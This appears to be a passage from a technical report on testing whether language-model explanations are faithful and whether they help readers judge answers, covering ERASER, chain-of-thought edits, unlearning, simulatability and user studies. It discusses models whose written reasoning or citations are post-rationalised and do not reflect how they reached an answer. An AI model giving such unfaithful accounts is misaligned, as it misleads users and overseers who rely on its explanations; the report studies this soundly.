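Passage 2 alone does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, so the explanation has left out a backup passage. Passages 2 and 4 together score only 0.16, but the whole context scores no higher, because the model gives 1889 a probability of 0.80 from memory. Like other removal tests, these two measures can't distinguish copying from recall; that requires value substitution.

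The last row shows that an explanation that names everything gets excellent scores but tells the reader nothing, so only explanations of similar length are comparable. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also score randomly chosen words, because the scores mean little without a baseline. On a set of film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words.

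### Inputs unlike anything in training

The standard objection to both measures, and to occlusion, is that deletion leaves broken text, which may cause part of the fall in probability.

One remedy is to randomly blank out some of the numbers in each word's vector instead of deleting whole words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, does this in its soft versions of the two measures. Soft comprehensiveness blanks out the most numbers in the important words, while soft sufficiency blanks out the fewest in those words.

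Dhaini and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on film reviews. Plain gradients came first on both soft measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.251 against 0.095 for DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. On a measure of how quickly performance falls as the top-ranked words are removed, DeepLIFT came first and plain gradients last. Dhaini and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, particularly on the soft measures, but their own results table contradicts this. The soft measures may well be an improvement, but they don't settle which method to trust.

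Another remedy is to retrain the model on damaged inputs so that they no longer differ from its training data. But the explanation then describes the retrained model, not the original one that produced the user's answer.

The problem is milder for whole passages, and an engineer can check for it by removing two other passages of similar length. In the table, removing passages 1 and 5 leaves the probability at 0.96, so the fall to 0.80 isn't caused by a shorter prompt. Replacing passages 2 and 4 with passages about a different tower would be a slightly stricter check, since the model would still receive five passages.

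### Agreement with human highlights

ERASER consists of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Researchers often grade an explanation by how well it matches those marks, but according to DeYoung and colleagues, such agreement measures plausibility and can't establish what the model relied on.

Annotators mark the text that justifies the answer, without reference to any model. In the Eiffel Tower example, they would mark the sentence in passage 2 that gives March 1889, whether the model used that sentence, relied on passage 4 or answered from memory. An explanation that always highlighted that sentence would get a perfect score in all three cases. If the model instead answered 1887 because of passage 3, the correct explanation would highlight a sentence that no annotator had marked, so it would get a low score.

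In the ERASER results, the explanation that agrees better with people sometimes scores worse on comprehensiveness. On MultiRC, whose questions draw on several sentences, attention weights agreed with people better than LIME did (0.244 against 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1). But attention scored only 0.036 on comprehensiveness, barely above the 0.029 for random words, while LIME scored 0.213. The two measures don't always conflict, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME did best on both.

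### Altering the reasoning text

If the explanation is the model's own reasoning, an investigator can edit it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried four kinds of edit in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mostly on one 175-billion-parameter model from 2023. The tests are still in use, although the results are now out of date.

| Edit | What should happen if the text matters | Problem it can reveal | Result in 2023 |
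|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The answer changes | The model had settled on the answer before writing | The answer changed in over 60% of cases on algebra problems and under 10% on three sets of school science questions |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model ignores what it wrote | Much the same ranking of tasks |
| Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The wording carries hidden information | Accuracy hardly changed |
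| Replace the text with dots | Accuracy falls to the level without reasoning | The benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the words | Dots gave no improvement |

Lanham and colleagues designed each of their four tests to rule out one way that a model's stated reasoning could be unfaithful, and they don't treat passing all four as proof that it is faithful. They also found that reasoning can change answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, yet only the answers to the algebra problems depended more on the written reasoning than the answers to these questions did.

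In the 1887 complaint, the second sentence of the reasoning dismissed March 1889 as probably the opening date. Suppose the engineer cuts the reasoning at different points and runs each version 100 times (the counts here are invented). The model answers 1887 in 4 runs with no reasoning, 15 with the first sentence, and 90 with the first two. The misreading in the second sentence therefore seems to be the main cause of the answer. If the model had answered 1887 in 90 runs with no reasoning, the reasoning would have had little effect on the answer.

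Inserted mistakes are harder to interpret. The engineer might change "January 1887" to "January 1886" in the reasoning and leave passage 3 alone. If the model still answers 1887, the altered sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the mistake using the passage. If it answers 1886, the reasoning text can clearly affect the answer, but a model that follows any text in its input would give the same result. All these edits also require an interface that accepts altered reasoning, which many commercial products don't offer.

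### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Editing the text of a model's reasoning does not change its weights, so the model can still recall a fact that the investigator has deleted from the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) remove the fact from the weights instead.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning, and keep it only if the two answers agree.
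2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Train the model briefly to make the content words of one sentence less likely, while holding its predictions for other text close to what they were.
4. Check that the sentence has become less likely, that the answers to 20 other questions have mostly stayed the same, and that the model still does as well on a general exam.
5. Ask the original question again, without reasoning. If the answer changes, count the sentence as faithful.
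6. Go back to the original weights and repeat with the next sentence.

A reasoning text passes the test if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Across four small models and four sets of questions, 22% to 71% of texts passed. Inserting a mistake changed the answer for 16% to 65% of the same texts. The training did little visible damage elsewhere. On average, at least 94.8% of the other answers stayed the same, and exam scores moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

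Tutek and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound on how much of the reasoning is faithful, because an answer can stay the same after the training even when the reasoning is faithful. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer.

The figure could also be too high, because some sentences in a reasoning text just state the conclusion. Training a model to treat "the tower was completed in 1889" as unlikely should change its answer to the Eiffel Tower question no matter how it reached that answer, and one such sentence is enough for the whole text to pass. It would be better to leave those sentences out of the test. Tutek and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly the training removed a step and how often the answer changed, and take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful.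 But heavier training could also disturb everything the model knows about the subject. Removing a fact about the same tower that the reasoning never mentions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The method has a narrow use in practice. It requires access to the model's weights, and it suits answers the model gives from memory, because with passage 2 in the prompt the model could still read the date. It also skips every question where reasoning changes the answer, and the reasoning probably matters most for those questions.

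### Predicting other answers

A good explanation of one of a model's answers should help someone predict its other answers. Simulatability measures how much the explanation helps, and it is useful for comparing different kinds of explanation because it applies to all of them.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran such a comparison with 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. One of three small open models answers the first question, and GPT-5-mini predicts how that model will answer the second. GPT-5-mini sees the passage, both questions and the first answer, and predicts once without an explanation of that answer and once with one. The table gives the rise in the percentage of predictions that exactly match the open model's actual answer.

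| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, by attribution score | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence plus its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution result rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
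| Most influential single word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The gap between reasoning text and self-explanations is large, and it persisted when Hong and Roth repeated the test on Llama with DeepSeek-R1 making the predictions. Oddly, adding the top words to the top sentence roughly halves the gain for two of the three models, even though it gives the predictor more information. So the test partly measures how well the predictor handles a particular format.

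### How much of the gain is about the model?

Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for Mistral and Qwen. Llama's reasoning can't describe what happened inside the other two models, so most of what the predictor learned must have been about the passage and the questions. For instance, it may have learned that the passage doesn't contain an answer, which helps predict any competent model's answers.

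The difference between 24.0 and 18.2 overstates what is specific to Llama, because some models may be easier to predict than others. A fairer comparison keeps the predicted models fixed. Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning improved predictions about them by an average of 20.3 points, only about 2 more than Llama's reasoning did.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the reasoning, the passage didn't mention such an office. From that, the predictor can be almost certain that the model will decline to answer, and the same would be true if a person had written the reasoning.

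In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same reasoning text, after another model had removed any statement of the final answer. On medical calculation questions, two models agreed in 25% of cases without reasoning text and in up to 66% with it. The models also converged on wrong answers. Reasoning text seems to push whichever model reads it toward a particular answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

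Hong and Roth also trained small student models to imitate a larger model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material. Reasoning text was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped the students. Attribution-based explanations often ranked differently in this test than in the prediction test. The study used one benchmark and a language model as the predictor, and people may get more or less from the same explanations.

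An investigator can reduce the problem by choosing follow-up questions for which the explanation implies a wrong answer. Suppose the explanation for the 1887 complaint is that the model confuses start dates with completion dates when the passages give both. The investigator writes down the start date as the predicted answer for 20 other buildings, then runs the questions. Knowing the right dates doesn't help with these predictions, so if most of them come true, the explanation gave some information about the model.

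### When the tests disagree

Zaman and Srivastava tested reasoning written by small Gemma and Llama models. Gemma's reasoning did comparatively well on the test that replaced the text with dots and poorly on the test that removed knowledge from the weights. Llama's did well on the second test. Gemma may depend more on what it has written and Llama more on what it has stored in its weights, in which case both tests are accurate but measure different things.

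Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined whether different faithfulness tests measure the same quality. They had three models write several reasoning texts per question and scored each text on one test. They then trained each model towards the high-scoring texts and checked whether it also improved on the other tests, as it should if all the tests measure the same quality.

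Improvement from training on one test carried over fairly well between tests that edit the text (contextual tests) and the test that removes knowledge from the weights (the parametric test). Training on the parametric test improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on a contextual test improved the parametric score in 40 of 48. Improvement carried over less well among the contextual tests. Training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, where chance would give 36. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases.

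That last result makes sense because the paraphrasing test requires a model to keep its answer after a change, while the other three require it to give a different one. A model that changes its answer after any change will do well on those three and badly on paraphrasing, even if its reasoning is no more accurate.

Sun and colleagues say that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists, and they don't claim that any of their six measures is valid. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. An investigator should therefore report what each test changed and what happened, instead of simply calling an explanation "faithful".

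### Testing the tests

To test whether a measure works, researchers need cases where they already know why the model answered as it did. They can create such cases by planting the reason. The prompt injection check on ContextCite did this for passages. According to Sun and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava did the same for reasoning text in a 2025 benchmark. They edited models to create pairs of texts, one faithful and one unfaithful, and checked whether each measure ranked the faithful one higher.

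For example, an engineer could edit a model so that it dates the Eiffel Tower's completion to 1893, then ask how old the tower was in 1900. If the model answers 7, an explanation that starts from 1893 is consistent with the edited model, while one that starts from 1889 isn't, even though 1889 is the correct date.

The benchmark has already improved the dots test by showing that a single set of three dots is more reliable than a long row of them, perhaps because long rows are so unlike ordinary text. But a planted reason is usually strong and simple, while an ordinary answer may depend on two passages, memory and the wording of the question together. So a measure may pass on planted cases and still fail on ordinary ones, though one that fails on planted cases is probably useless.

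The alternative is to ask experts. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label more than 1,000 reasoning texts by four models as faithful or unfaithful, then used the labels to grade eleven detection methods, including two simple baselines. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that the experts had labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful texts that the method flagged.

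| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning | Logic questions | Factual questions | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 |
| Cutting the text short | 48.6 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| Inserting mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| A language model judges the whole text | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 |

The language model judge did best here and in most other comparisons. It did less well on text by stronger models, scoring between 41.6 and 54.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemini's answers to biology questions, it scored 42.5, while the method of cutting the text short scored 63.2.

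These results are much weaker evidence about faithfulness than they appear. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning, so the specialists looked for visible signs such as contradictions and one-sided justifications. A language model that reads the text can check for the same signs. Tests that intervene on the model measure something else, so they score lower whenever the two differ. The most common sign, at 24% of cases, was a skipped step, which by Zaman and Srivastava's distinction may make a text incomplete without making it unfaithful. The specialists also called 52% of texts with a wrong answer unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with a right one. This may be because poor reasoning is less faithful or only because it looks less faithful.

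The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a method agrees with careful readers, much like the human highlights in ERASER. The high agreement between the two specialists doesn't change this, because they discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The benchmark could still help an operator find badly argued answers.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared a model's activations when it answers directly with its activations when it answers after reasoning. They used a network that breaks activations down into features, much as in circuit tracing, and listed the features active in both cases at the point where the model gives its answer. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

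Across five models and four datasets, the overlap was generally high, but it barely predicted the effect of removing the shared features. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a reason for caution about any method that only compares representations. Removing the shared features did have an effect, whereas removing the same number of features that were active only in the direct run changed the probability very little. Some of the shared features that mattered most represented concepts that never appeared in the written reasoning.

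Wang and colleagues treat a large fall in the answer's probability as evidence that the reasoning is faithful, but the fall may have a simpler explanation. They used only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and they read the features at the answer itself. Many of the shared features may therefore represent the answer, for instance "1889", and removing them would make "1889" less likely whatever the reasoning was. They could check this by replacing the model's reasoning with a different argument for the same answer. If removing the features shared with that argument lowered the answer's probability just as much, the test would be detecting the answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

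## Testing whether explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help anyone decide whether to believe the answer. Hong and Roth measured usefulness with a language model as the reader, so they did not test what people would do with the same text. To test this, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept.

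In most of these experiments, an explanation is any supporting text shown beside an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. The results still matter because most products show this kind of text.

### What to measure

In the simplest design, a researcher randomly assigns readers to see answers with or without explanations. Readers make a correct decision when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. The researcher needs to measure acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers, since an explanation may raise both.

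Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 75% to 88% and of wrong answers from 45% to 60% (these figures are invented). Whether the explanations improve decisions then depends on how often the system is right.

| System is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations | Correct decisions if readers accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 55% = 71% | 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 40% = 78.4% | 80% |
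| 50% of the time | 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 55% = 65% | 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 40% = 64% | 50% |

The explanations help if the system is right more than about 54% of the time. But they don't make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrinks from 30 points to 28. Readers of the better system gain only because they accept more answers, both right and wrong, and they would do even better if they accepted every answer without reading it.

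Counting decisions also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Among 1,000 answers from the better system, explanations lead readers to accept 104 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. Readers would be better off without the explanations if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which seems likely for drug doses.

Readers' confidence, the time they take and the number of follow-up questions they ask can help show why acceptance changed. A reader who feels surer of a wrong answer is less likely to check it. Extra time may mean that readers are checking, or just that they have more to read. Fewer follow-up questions may mean that readers have what they need or that they have stopped looking, so these questions also need to be counted separately for right and wrong answers.

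An operator can run such a test on its own product, but a good system produces few wrong answers. To detect a rise from 45% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that readers accept, the test needs about 170 judgements of wrong answers in each group (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each group must judge about 3,400 answers to include that many wrong ones. Researchers often reduce this number by making half the answers wrong, but readers who notice so many errors may become warier than usual.

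### Older systems

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people were with its help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%.

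One study chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Among its 1,626 participants, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

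González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, got a better result with a system that found answers in Wikipedia. They assigned 75 people to each of seven conditions, and each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. People who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of answers correctly. Hearing the system's confidence as well raised this to 68.1%, and adding the sentence that contained the answer raised it to 75.6%. People who saw the whole passage on a screen reached 77.6%. Evidence also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. They accepted 40% of them with confidence alone, 34% with the spoken sentence and 30% with the written passage.

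One likely reason for the difference is that a retrieved passage gives readers information they lacked, while highlights in a beer review only mark text they can already see. The choice of questions also favoured the passages, because the researchers left out cases where the system was right but its passage did not justify the answer.

People made mistakes even when they could see the evidence. For example, when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and gave a sentence saying that 30 teams play in two leagues, with 15 in each. The sentence shows that the answer is wrong, but its opening words, "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", misled many people. Overlapping words of this kind accounted for 30% to 35% of errors. In another 60% to 65%, the evidence sounded plausible but didn't answer the question.

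### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested supporting text from a modern language model. They first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person agreed with it in the end. People said that explanations, sources and contradictions affected how far they relied on an answer, so the researchers tested all three in a larger experiment.

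In that experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each of Theta's responses had an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers wrote the responses in advance using ChatGPT and took the links from the search engine Perplexity. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for right answers and the second for wrong ones.

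| Measure | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.55; 4.92 | 5.26; 5.47 | 5.50; 5.43 | 5.83; 5.61 |
| Minutes spent | 1.05; 0.89 | 1.08; 1.05 | 1.24; 1.39 | 1.30; 1.44 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 71.4%; 65.3% | 28.2%; 27.6% | 34.4%; 47.1% | 12.7%; 25.6% |
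| Rating of the justification, from 1 to 7 | 2.58; 2.81 | 5.52; 5.51 | 4.45; 3.90 | 5.99; 5.44 |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. Whether the answer was right or wrong, explanations more than halved the share of participants who wanted to ask anything further. With sources alone, participants agreed more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong. They spent longest on wrong answers that came with sources, perhaps because they found a conflict and tried to resolve it.

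In the first column, people agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often matched what people already believed. Agreement in this experiment therefore measures prior belief as well as trust in Theta.

Whether sources work better alone or with an explanation depends on the system's accuracy. In the experiment, participants gave the correct answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If they had agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would have been correct 69.2% of the time with sources alone and 74.2% with both. At those rates of agreement, adding an explanation helps when the system's accuracy is above about 57%, though people who knew that a system was usually right would probably agree with it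 more often anyway.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the source may not account for the whole difference. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, but the audits of deployed assistants found many citations that didn't support the claim beside them. Such links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

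Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't). For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and these weren't assigned at random, so the answers to those questions may have been easier to recognize as wrong even without the contradictions.

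Nine of the 16 people interviewed took ChatGPT's supporting text, at least in some cases, as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answer. One of them said that a citation implies the information came from that source. Readers who think this way will mistake a post-rationalised citation to passage 2 for a record of where 1889 came from.

### Giving the case against an answer

If supporting text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, adding opposing arguments might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 25 people in each of five conditions. The participants had finished high school and judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and half the answers were wrong.

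| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Responses rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their table supports this only for the one-sided argument, since acceptance of wrong answers didn't rise with the full reasoning or the summary. They also say that only the two-sided argument improved both rates, but the summary also improved both, though by less. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers is roughly one standard error. Two-sided arguments are promising but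 still need a larger trial.

### Linking a claim to the steps behind it

Another approach is to show how the system computed a claim. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses records of visits to a shopping website. It may report, for example, that 31.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts. Pointing at the number opens a panel showing that the chatbot selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. These steps produced the number, so the panel is an explanation in this report's strict sense.

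Two experiments had 90 people each. Participants rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate) and saw the cited steps, the program code or no explanation. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong.

| Statements | No explanation | Code | Cited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Right, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
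| Wrong, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The fall from 1.63 to −2.17 is very large, but the interface had marked the wrong statements in red and highlighted the mismatch in the panel, so the result mainly shows that people believe a warning. A real system could give such a warning only if it had already detected the error. The result for code is more informative because the code made wrong statements seem much less accurate even though nobody had marked the errors and 16 of the 30 participants in that group had little or no programming experience. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiments don't show whether they would have made better decisions.

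### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

Asking users whether an explanation helped is far easier than testing their decisions, but people tend to find an explanation helpful when it convinces them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers who rated the full reasoning text as helpful accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Readers rated the one-sided argument most helpful and accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it.

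Ratings can also miss real differences. González and colleagues found that at least 80% of people called the system's responses helpful in every condition except the bare answer, although the share of correct decisions in those conditions ranged from 68.1% to 77.6%. Half of the people who heard only the answer also called it helpful. Stated trust is no better a guide to behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks answers about research papers into claims and evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model when using this interface than when using an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

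*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares the explanations people prefer with those that help them find errors. Fifty people saw GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with a planted mistake. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, got 26% of the votes, but people found the planted mistake in only 57.1% of cases when they used it. Plain step-by-step reasoning got 22% of the votes, and people found the mistake in 95.5% of cases.

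The gap in finding errors is large, but the gap in preference is only two people. Lim and colleagues also stress that people more often reported errors that weren't there when they read the formats they preferred (19.2% of sound texts for the plan, against 7.7% for plain reasoning). Each person judged each format only once in this task, so that difference is probably about three people. A third format, which splits the problem into smaller questions, also weakens the claimed mismatch. People voted it best for locating errors, and they did locate 90.5% of the errors with it.

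### Why automatic scores are no substitute

Developers often score explanations automatically instead of testing them with people. HotpotQA, for example, has a public ranking of systems that must answer a question and pick out the sentences that support the answer. The ranking uses joint F1, which combines how closely the answer and the supporting sentences each match those chosen by human annotators.

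Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, checked such scores against the opinions of 75 people. They tested ten systems from the ranking and five artificial ones, including one that gave the annotators' answers and sentences. Five people used each system for 25 questions, then rated how usable it was and how much its explanations helped them judge the answer and understand how the system had reached it. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5. The system that gave the annotators' answers and sentences gets a perfect automatic score by definition, but it ranked only in the middle for usability. People found it slightly less usable than a system that gave the same correct answers with every sentence from all ten retrieved articles.

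The correlations between joint F1 and human ratings also seemed to weaken as developers kept competing on the score. In a moving 12-month window, they fell from moderately positive to low or negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The trend is weak evidence, though, because there were only ten real systems spread over several years, so each window must have held very few.

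The low correlations are harder to dismiss, but they don't show whether the automatic scores or the human measures are flawed. The human measures were mostly ratings, which can mislead for the reasons above. An automatic score that predicts ratings badly could in principle still predict well whether people make correct decisions. Schuff and colleagues recommend recording people's behaviour as well as their opinions, and reporting several measures without averaging them.

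### What readers wrongly infer from reasoning text

The experiments so far test whether readers can judge an answer. An investigator reading a model's reasoning wants to work out which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people do this. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences had influenced a later one.

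Participants chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

Part of the failure comes from how the test defines a cause. In one example, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters". A reader would trace this to the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but the official answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the sentence with the length changes nothing, because the original problem also contains it. The same problem arises with passages 2 and 4, where removing one copy of a fact has no effect. It may also explain why people scored 20.9% on Qwen's reasoning, which is below chance. They may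 have consistently picked sentences that contained the relevant fact, when the correct answers were sentences whose removal changed what the model wrote next.

Even so, the result is a useful warning. Someone who reads the reasoning behind the 1887 complaint will probably form a clear story about which sentence mattered, but feeling certain of that story or having a colleague agree with it isn't good evidence that it's right.

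### How to present an explanation

Explanations seem to reduce error when they contain something readers can easily check against the answer. A passage on the screen meets this condition better than a link, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. A fluent argument for the answer gives readers more reasons to believe it without making it easier to check.

For the 1887 complaint, a good display would put short quotations from two passages beside the answer. Passage 3 says that work began in January 1887, and passage 2 says that the builders finished in March 1889. Almost any reader could then see the mistake. Showing the model's reasoning, which dismissed March 1889 as probably the opening date, would make the mistake harder to see. An operator could also use software to find and highlight contradictions between an answer and its passages, as Kim and colleagues suggest.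 They also propose placing sources above the explanation, so that readers see the evidence first.

The amount of text should depend on the medium. González and colleagues found that listeners made fewer correct decisions after hearing a full passage than after hearing a single sentence (70.4% against 75.6%), and nearly 65% of them called the passage too long. On a screen, the full passage worked at least as well as the sentence. There is little evidence that varying the content with the system's confidence helps. Bansal and colleagues explained only the AI's first choice when it was confident and added the alternative when it wasn't, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

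The display should also distinguish evidence for the answer from a description of what the model used to produce it. A note such as "Passage 2 gives this date" shows the reader where to check the answer. The note "The system gives the same date without its passages" describes the model's behavior, and an operator should display it only after running the system on that question without the passages.

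### Lay readers, experts and auditors

A lay reader usually has to decide only whether to rely on an answer, and has little time to do it. The relevant sentence, a working link and a visible warning about any conflict will serve that reader better than attribution scores such as Shapley values for each passage.

Experts can check the substance of an answer themselves, so they need the information that would let them disagree with it. A doctor who asks about a dose would want the guideline's date, the patients it applies to and any retrieved source that gives a different dose. Long reasoning may distract experts. When participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 63.6% with the full reasoning text. This group was probably small, because the researchers had recruited people who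 would find the problems too hard.

An auditor has to find out why the system behaves as it does over many answers, and text written to satisfy users is poor evidence for that. The auditor needs the stored prompts, the model version and the results of tests that changed the input, including any that contradicted the operator's explanation. If the operator says its explanations help users, the auditor should ask how often users accepted right and wrong answers, with and without the explanations. Users could report high satisfaction while accepting more wrong answers than before.

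## Monitoring why a system answers as it does over time

An explanation that an auditor tested in March may no longer hold in June, because the operator may since have reworded the prompt, added documents and moved to a newer model. If these changes made more answers wrong, users would probably complain. A change in how the system reaches its answers is easier to miss, since the share of correct answers can stay the same.

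For example, a new model might answer the Eiffel Tower question from memory, whereas the old one used the passages. It would still give 1889 and cite passage 2. A system can also start taking most of its answers from one website, or favouring whichever passage comes first in the prompt. These changes don't lower accuracy until the website has an error or the first passage is the wrong one.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG products by giving each the same 1,000 documents and asking it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. When the products answered, they were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time, but they differed widely on the 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents. A system that relies on its documents should decline to answer such questions. CustomGPT.ai's product answered them in 16.7% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2%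 and Google's in 98.1%.

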